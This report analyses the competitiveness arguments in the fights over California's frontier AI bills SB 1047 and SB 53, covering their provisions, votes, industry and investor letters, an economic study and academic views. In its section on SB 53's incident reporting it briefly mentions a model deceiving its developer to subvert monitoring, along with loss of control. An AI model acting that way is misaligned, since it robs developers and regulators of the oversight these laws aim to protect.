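# Competitiveness arguments in the fights over California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

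## What did California's two frontier AI bills require, and what is a competitiveness argument?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the AI models that take the most computation to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

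Both bills open with a finding that California leads the world in AI, and much of the fight over them was about whether it would keep that lead. Opponents warned that SB 1047 would drive AI work out of the state and weaken the American lead. Supporters answered that safety rules build trust and so help the industry. Both sides were making competitiveness arguments, which are claims that a rule will make a place lose its lead in an industry or will strengthen that lead. The legislature even put a mild version of the supporters' claim into SB 53, in a finding that transparency can advance competition. How plausible these claims are depends first on what the bills would require companies to do.

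### SB 1047 in its final form

The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The bill had no revenue test, so it would have covered a start-up with no customers that spent enough on one training run.

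The duties depended on the definition of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity were included too.

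Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests. The strictest provision prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

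The shutdown duty covered only training runs and those copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. A company that had published a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines. It did have to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model posed no unreasonable risk, and copies modified by strangers could count as derivatives. Much of the worry about open-weight models (those with published weights) was about the duty to take reasonable care.

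From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The theft or escape of model weights could have counted as an incident even if nobody had been harmed.

The bill made the attorney general responsible for enforcement, with the power to seek injunctions, damages and civil penalties. The main penalty for a developer was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. The maximums were therefore $10 million and $30 million at the bill's $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar training run. These penalties applied only if the violation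 caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The smallest cluster covered had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which it would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in under twelve days. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who reported concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. It also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller firms, though only if a later budget paid for it.

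Several of these provisions date from amendments that Wiener announced in mid-August 2024. Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, and the enrolled text matches his list on the main points. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its remaining tasks to an existing agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. He also made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning permanent and cut a rule that would have required developers and cloud providers to charge uniform prices. Forecasts from June or July 2024 were therefore about a harsher bill than the one Newsom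 vetoed, which matters when scoring them.

### SB 53 and how it differs

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and places most of the duties on large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.

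SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, applies safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but lets the company choose its own standards. The company may later loosen those standards if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

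Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers' reports need to include little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. In addition, they must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

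Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline applies to a narrower set of incidents. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count even without injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

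The statute caps penalties at one million US dollars per violation, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* wrongly gives the maximum as 10 million US dollars for repeated violations. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

The statute also does not require companies to undergo audits. A company must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but it could truthfully disclose that none did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that this leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom has since signed two separate laws on AI audits, SB 813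 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, although its headline suggests that audits are compulsory.

Whistleblower protections also shrank because late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In the final text, the new safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

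| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost; fine-tuning from 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Company size | No test | Main duties start above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Protocol, with a duty of reasonable care behind it | Published framework, which the company must follow |
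| Ban on release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Computing-cluster operators | Customer checks, records, cut-off capability | No duties |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then up to 30%; only for harm or imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |
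| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if funded | Plan due by January 2027, if funded |

The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. That holds for most of the table, with two exceptions. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for a missing document even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 also covers models that pass 10^26 operations at a cost of less than $100 million, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

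The main dates, with final vote counts, are these:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. That month he also convenes a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.
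- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 28 May 2025: the Senate passes it, 37–0.
- 17 June 2025: the Working Group publishes its final report.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener announces amendments that add the transparency duties.
- 12 September 2025: the Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7.
- 13 September 2025: the Senate concurs, 29–8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.

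Some sources still give other figures for the 2024 votes. Ghaffary (2024), reporting on the evening of the Assembly vote, gave the count as 41–9, while *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener, gave it as 49–15. The roll call in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, lists 48 members in favour. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also from Wiener, gives the final Senate vote as 29–9, which is one too few in favour.

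The vote counts for SB 53 come from *CA SB53* (2025) on LegiScan, another tracking site. When the Senate voted 37–0 in May 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* dates the disclosure duties to July, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators agreed on regulating developers.

### Five claims under one name

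In this debate, "competitiveness" referred to at least five predictions, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. All five are hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect. Its critics' forecasts can be checked only against what companies did while it was pending, or against the effects of SB 53, which lacks the release ban, audits and larger penalties the critics objected to. Because SB 53 is the lighter law, damage after it passed would support their forecasts, but an absence of damage would not prove them wrong about SB 1047.

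Relocation means moving a company's headquarters, legal seat, staff or founders out of California. Each should be counted separately, because a company can change its legal seat on paper and leave every engineer in San Francisco. The claim that a law drives companies away is supported if covered developers leave, or founders of new frontier companies settle elsewhere, at a higher rate than before the law and than Californian software firms outside its scope, which face the same taxes and rents. The claim fails if covered developers stay and keep hiring in the state. Executives' stated reasons are weak evidence, since a threat to leave is also a way to bargain.

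Instead of relocating, a company can decline to offer a product to customers in California. This market withdrawal is the easiest of the five to check, because it only requires seeing whether a model that people in Nevada can use is missing or late in California. A withdrawal supports the claim only if the developer withdrew because of the safety law and not, say, a privacy or copyright dispute. Withdrawal deprives Californian users of a product, whereas relocation deprives the state of jobs and tax revenue.

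The chilling effect is harder to see, because it consists of investments and releases that never happen. Critics of SB 1047 worried most about open-weight models. They argued that developers might face liability for harmful modifications by others and so stop publishing weights, according to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*. The final text softened this liability by counting a harm only if the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled it, but it kept the duty of care over derivatives. SB 53 has no such duty, and its critics complain more generally of undue burdens that could inhibit innovation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

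Signs of a chilling effect would include training runs that cluster just below a legal threshold, a fall in open-weight releases above the threshold while releases below it continue, or a drop in California's share of AI investment relative to comparable states. If none of these appears over several years, the effect is absent or too small to matter much. A drop in total investment alone would be weak evidence, because interest rates and investor sentiment also affect it.

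The claim about China holds only if the law slows Californian developers, the rest of the American industry fails to make up the loss, and Chinese developers gain ground as a result. A narrowing gap between the best American and Chinese models is necessary evidence but far from sufficient, because chip access, spending and research talent also affect the gap. A narrowing that follows documented compliance delays, such as releases held back for a filing, would support the claim. The claim is weak if the gap holds, or if it narrows with no sign of such delays. Relocation within the country fits this claim poorly, because a laboratory that leaves California for Texas remains in the United States.

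Patchwork costs arise when states regulate the same conduct differently and a national company has to satisfy all of them. The objection is about who makes the rules, so someone can hold it and still want a strict federal law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, but La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company said it would prefer federal rules to fragmented state ones. SB 53 partly addresses this concern. It blocks new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

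The claim depends on how much extra work each additional state law creates. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The added cost is small if one safety framework and one reporting procedure satisfy all three states. The claim holds if the states require different documents on different deadlines, or if one state requires what another forbids.

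## What did AI companies and investors predict SB 1047 would do?

In 2024, companies, investors and trade groups sent Wiener, the Assembly and Newsom many letters opposing SB 1047. In most of them, they predicted that developers would leave California or stop publishing open-weight models. Several of the best-known letters predate the mid-August amendments and contain objections to clauses that Wiener then cut.

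### Leaving California

OpenAI (2024), the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments were public. It predicted that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter gives no number or date for the departures and does not connect them to any specific duty in the bill. OpenAI mainly objected to a state writing such rules at all. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for the few people who understand them. Wiener's office replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter criticized no single provision. That is nearly right, since OpenAI mentions the safety protocols and the attorney general's role only as tasks better left to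 the federal government. OpenAI's main objection does little to support its forecast, because engineers have little reason to leave California just because the state, rather than Congress, wrote a rule.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued in its letter of 2 August that SB 1047 would probably lead developers to build outside California. The firm said nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, so every developer would have to build the required shutdown capability before training. It argued that hackers could exploit this capability as easily as regulators could use it, so developers would have to choose between an insecure model and a large fine.

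The first step of this argument is weak, because a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has normally budgeted for it. The firm also thought the shutdown duty covered copies outside the developer's control, which the final text ruled out. Moving out of California would help a company only if the law then stopped applying to it, which Andreessen Horowitz asserted and Wiener disputed.

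Another reason to leave was fear of prosecution. In early summer, the bill required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, but argued that officers would be swearing to guesses about unlikely disasters, and that their lawyers would make them list every conceivable danger. In a June letter signed by more than 140 founders, the start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, quote Wiener calling this claim "completely and utterly untrue", as well as the founders' warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". The August amendments removed this reason to leave by removing the perjury penalty.

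The National Venture Capital Association was more worried about the burden of compliance, which it argued on 6 August would fall hardest on small teams and encourage them to move to other states or countries (NVCA, 2024). It added that "even a slight migration" of start-ups could hurt California's budget, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes. The association was apparently objecting to an older draft, since it criticised a requirement to exclude any "hazardous capability", while the text that Andreessen Horowitz had quoted four days earlier used the terms "critical harm" and "reasonable assurance".

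The number of start-ups the bill would have covered depends on its $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "largely meaningless" because many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a particular model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that limit applied to companies fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained the models the firm counted from scratch.

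The firm expected cheaper computing to bring many more start-ups under the bill, and compared it to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that were slower than a modern phone. The comparison fits a rule based only on the number of computing operations. The final bill also had a $100 million cost threshold, so a training run of a given size would have dropped out of its scope as computing got cheaper. More companies would have come under the bill only as they began to spend that much on a single model.

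Some of the other relocation claims are too vague to check. CalMatters, a state politics news organization, quotes Google's prediction that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". It does not report which provision Google blamed, and nobody keeps such a ranking. Two national technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom that the bill would "inevitably lead innovators to consider doing business elsewhere", which could be true even if no company ever left.

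None of these opponents said in the letters that it would leave California. OpenAI described itself as a San Francisco company that shared the concern, and Andreessen Horowitz wrote about what developers would do. Press accounts of the letters from Meta, Google and Y Combinator report no such threat. A credible plan to leave would have been a large developer's strongest leverage, so the absence of one is some evidence against an exodus, at least among the companies the bill covered.

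### Withheld products and closed models

OpenAI also quoted a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, who saw a "real risk" that companies would "simply not release models in California". OpenAI agreed with her but did not say it would withhold anything. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Europe, where Apple and Meta had recently announced they would hold back AI products because of EU regulation. These cases show that companies sometimes withhold products from a market because of its rules, but they are only loosely comparable to SB 1047. According to the article the firm cites on Apple, the cause was the EU's competition law for large technology companies, not a safety law.

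The forecast about open-weight models was better supported. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and in June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener about the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as saying that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required tests for which no benchmarks existed. Another edition of the Politico newsletter, *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), reports his argument that developers would be liable for events they could not prevent and would respond by keeping their models closed, which would deprive small businesses of a way to compete. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open release. Both points were broadly true, but they did not address Sherman's prediction that developers would choose to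 close their models and that start-ups would be harmed as a result.

Engine (2024), a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, argued that SB 1047 would harm them by leaving fewer models to build on. A start-up that builds on an open model skips the most expensive part of development and can spend its money on adapting the model to its product. If large developers publish less, or fewer companies train models, start-ups have less to choose from and pay more. Engine suggested that developers might turn to other kinds of AI work or build outside California. It blamed the requirement that developers determine a model is safe before training it, which it said would be guesswork. The final bill required developers to assess critical harm before release instead, so that complaint no longer applied, but start-ups still depended on open models. Engine did support CalCompute, though, and asked lawmakers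 to pursue it in another bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest business coalition against the bill. In its veto request of 6 September, CalChamber (2024) said that liability would end the open release of large models. It compared a model's developer to an engine designer held "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone later built around the engine. This comparison misdescribed the bill, which by then required only reasonable care.

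A better question in the letter was whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out misuse by a third party. The bill left that to the courts, and cautious company lawyers might have advised against publishing weights until the courts ruled. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that SB 1047 would not have applied to the Llama models Meta released in July 2024. Any chilling effect would have begun with their larger successors. Of all the letters' predictions, the one that the bill would discourage open releases had the clearest basis in the version Newsom received, because the amendments kept the duty of care over modified copies.

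The coalition also expected investment to move to other technology hubs in the United States and abroad, because the bill would regulate the development of a technology instead of its uses. It said the state budget would suffer.

### China and the patchwork

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. The firm went further on its campaign website, claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Chamber's coalition warned more vaguely that other countries would dominate AI. It also predicted that the bill's customer checks and shutdown requirement would drive customers away from American cloud providers.

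Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made the only one of these forecasts with a deadline. He told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. He said three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking he helped devise, were already Chinese. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the forecast was never tested. If Chinese open models overtook American ones anyway, that would show only that they could do so without SB 1047.

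Most of the letters include the objection that SB 1047 would add to a patchwork of differing rules. CalChamber (2024) had complained in March that the bill would add confusion to increasingly fragmented rules. OpenAI wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws", and Engine said that start-ups find one national standard easier to follow than several. The venture capital association argued that the bill diverged from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the federal government. None of the four estimated what a second set of rules would cost. The federal standard was also less secure than the association implied, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, as CalMatters reported in August 2024.

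The table sorts the main predictions by claim. A prediction counts as testable if it includes an observable outcome and a size or date, and as partly testable if it includes only the outcome.

| Claim | Prediction | Made by | Provision blamed | Who would suffer | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Engineers and founders leave California | OpenAI | None singled out | State economy | Partly |
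| Relocation | Developers build outside California | Andreessen Horowitz | Shutdown capability | State economy | Partly |
| Relocation | Start-ups move to other states or countries | NVCA | Compliance burden | Start-ups, state budget | Partly |
| Relocation | California struggles to keep AI talent | Y Combinator founders, in Gardiner and Korte | Liability for misuse, perjury | Start-ups | No |
| Relocation | California becomes one of the least favourable places for AI | Google, in CalMatters | None reported | Developers | No |
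| Market withdrawal | Companies do not release models in California | OpenAI, quoting Lofgren | None singled out | Californian users | Partly |
| Chilling effect | Developers stop publishing the weights of large models | Meta, in *Big Tech and the little guy*; CalChamber | Liability for others' misuse | Start-ups, researchers | Partly |
| Chilling effect | Developers turn away from building models | Engine | Safety determination before training | Start-ups | Partly |
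| Chilling effect | Investment goes to other technology hubs | CalChamber | Regulating development instead of uses | State budget | Partly |
| China | Foreign open models overtake American ones within a year | Stoica, in CalMatters | The bill as a whole | American developers | Yes, if the bill had passed |
| China | China takes the lead in AI | Andreessen Horowitz, in Transformer | The bill as a whole | United States | No |
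| Other foreign rivals | Customers leave American cloud providers | CalChamber | Customer checks, shutdown capability | Cloud companies | Partly |
| Patchwork | Conflicting rules confuse developers | NVCA, Engine, OpenAI | State regulation as such | Start-ups above all | No |

### The Encina analysis

The Chamber could cite an economic study. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, dated 12 August 2024, concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. It does not estimate how many firms, jobs or dollars would go, or when, and says the loss is difficult to quantify because the industry is so young. It adds up the value of what California already has, which is the most the state could lose if every company left.

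Encina argues that the bill would cause an exodus, first because start-ups could not tell whether salaries, data or earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million threshold. It adds that growing computing power would bring more models under the bill. Both points come from a question-and-answer page that Andreessen Horowitz published in June. Encina then cites research in which one method of attack got around the safeguards of several leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and infers that developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk.

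The final bill settled part of the first question by counting only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices. A later coalition letter, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, objected that an average price is hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own terms. This is a problem for a company spending close to $100 million, but not for one spending $5 million. Legal uncertainty also does not by itself make companies close or move, and Encina did not survey firms or look at earlier laws to find out how often it does.

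The figures also have problems. Encina says that California's revenue from capital gains taxes rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase", but the increase is about 132 percent. The Chamber repeated the error in its article on the study, *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, although understating the growth did not help its case. The larger problem is that the total covers capital gains from every source, including property and shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI. Encina admits that AI companies produced "just a portion" of the revenue but does not say how large a portion.

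Its income tax figure is also too broad. Encina estimates that research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology, paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023, on 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages. This industry category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Encina, but also laboratories that do no AI work. Even if every job in the category were an AI job, the loss would depend on how much of the tax base left, which Encina does not estimate. The state would lose about $19 million a year if 1 percent left and about $930 million if half did.

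The Chamber's article leaves out Encina's caveat about quantifying the loss. It also repeats that Bay Area companies accounted for 59 percent of American AI job postings, but omits the same study's figure of 15.31 percent for all of California. The two figures come from different data providers and cannot be measuring the same thing.

In its September letter, the Chamber said future tax revenue "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars" was at risk, but did not explain how it had reached that figure or what period it covered. If it meant a yearly loss, that would be at most about 5 percent of Encina's $1.86 billion. A loss that small is hard to reconcile with "substantial portions" of the industry leaving.

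### Anthropic and Musk

Two people who ran frontier AI companies took the other side, though without much enthusiasm. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It shared some of the opponents' worries, writing that the planned Frontier Model Division had such a broad mandate that it might end up harming start-ups or impeding innovation in general. Anthropic also thought detailed rules were premature, because its executives had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

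Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic also wanted to drop the customer checks for computing clusters, narrow the whistleblower rules and allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours. It had by then applied its own safety policy to two major product launches, and considered such policies a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on a model.

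Wiener accepted only some of these changes. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". It called the compliance burden feasible and said the amendments had greatly reduced its worries about innovation. It still disliked the audit rules, the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and several provisions it had asked Wiener to cut. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter was not strictly an endorsement.

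OpenAI sent its letter on the same day as Anthropic, from the same city and about the same duties, but it predicted departures from California, while Anthropic predicted costs that a company like itself could manage. Both companies thought national-security risks belonged with the federal government in principle, but Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, because it expected the potential for serious misuse within one to three years. Anthropic's cost estimate deserves more weight because it drew on experience of running a safety policy, and OpenAI's letter offered no evidence about costs. The estimate is less informative about open-weight developers, since Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and would not have been responsible for modifications made by strangers.

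Elon Musk, who owns the frontier AI developer xAI, backed the bill on 26 August. He wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, and that he had called for AI regulation for more than 20 years. He made no prediction about jobs or investment and did not argue against the forecasts of harm.

### What each side had to gain

Andreessen Horowitz had over $35 billion in committed capital, and anything that made AI start-ups harder to fund would have hurt its returns. About half the companies that Y Combinator supported were AI-related, according to Gardiner and Korte. Meta had a more specific interest, because liability for modified copies would have fallen mainly on companies that publish weights. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama more than 300 million times, CalMatters reports.

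Anthropic had interests too, since it already had a safety policy and a law requiring one would have burdened it less than a rival starting from nothing. In its August letter, it complained that some companies still had no such policy. But its July letter lists similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, so a head start on compliance cannot fully explain Anthropic's position. Its investors may also have influenced it. The Nation (2024) reports that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon. Both sell cloud computing, and the customer checks that Anthropic wanted to delete would have applied to cloud companies. Musk was competing with OpenAI and suing it, and a rule that slowed the leading developers might have helped xAI catch up.

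Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would favour large technology companies, because they have "armies of lawyers" and start-ups do not. Google, Meta and OpenAI still lobbied against it, probably because they expected the direct costs and the liability to outweigh any protection from smaller rivals.

The opponents' forecasts were also less independent than the volume of opposition suggests. The National Venture Capital Association signed the Chamber's letter of 6 September. Six days later it sent Newsom its own letter (NVCA, 2024), which repeats the passage about investment moving to other technology hubs almost word for word. A sentence in its August letter about a "chilling effect on AI research and development" closely matches one in a letter from several policy groups, which Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes. OpenAI took its warning about withheld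 models from Lofgren, and Encina took its main points about start-ups from Andreessen Horowitz.

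## How did researchers disagree about SB 1047's effect on innovation?

Some university researchers also predicted that SB 1047 would discourage open-weight releases, which they often rely on because they cannot afford to train large models themselves. Other researchers expected the bill to do little harm to innovation, or even to help it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, opposed it.

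### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made the best-known academic case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* on 6 August 2024. She argued that it would do most damage to the public sector, universities and small firms, which were already at a disadvantage to large technology companies. She objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable along with anyone who misused it. Developers cannot predict every use of a model, she wrote, so they would "pull back and act defensively". She also thought the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might be deleted.

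The California Chamber of Commerce publicised her op-ed the day after it was published, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Members of Congress later cited it, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.

Other academics signed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, along with founders, investors and engineers. Its 228 listed signatures include a few people twice. Ion Stoica, who had forecast that Chinese open models would overtake American ones, signed first, and LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. The letter predicts a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Some signers added more specific comments. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which AI safety research also needs. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked Newsom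 to regulate uses of AI instead, so that people would not be afraid to release open models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, also argued publicly that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Faculty and students at several University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a separate statement against the bill.

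In a comment on the veto letter, Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote that because of the bill his company had "begun the process of moving our corporate offices out of CA". This went further than anything in the large companies' letters and is a rare case of a company claiming to act on the threat of relocation. Nous would have had a developer's duties under the bill only if it spent enough on a single model to pass the cost thresholds.

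Some researchers argued that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. Once weights are public, anyone can download them, train the model further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see who uses the copies or take them back. A company that keeps its weights private has more control over whether its model contributes to a disaster, because it can monitor its customers and cut off a dangerous one. If developers might have to pay for harm that strangers cause with a published model, their easiest way to avoid that risk is to stop publishing new ones. Universities and small firms would then lose the models they study and build on. The AI Alliance, a group of AI developers and users, expected start-ups to depend more on proprietary systems as a result. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the group added that this would contradict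 the bill's stated aim of keeping AI innovation accessible to academics and start-ups.

This argument works even if no university or start-up ever has to comply with the bill, so the $100 million threshold does not rebut it. Li also claimed that universities might have to comply one day, if governments gave them enough money to train very large models. But the bill defined a developer as a private person, company or other "nongovernmental organization", so a state university such as Berkeley might have been exempt, though Stanford, which is private, would not have been.

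### The case for the bill

Hinton and Bengio replied the day after Li's op-ed, together with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "remarkably light-touch", because developers would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or a permit. They wrote that it was "false" that the bill would hamper innovation and cause start-ups to leave, and gave five reasons:

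- The bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which is out of reach for all but the largest start-ups.
- Large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions.
- Similar rules in Europe and China were more restrictive.
- The bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. It would be "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety measures.
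- Basic safety checks would strengthen the public confidence that AI companies need.

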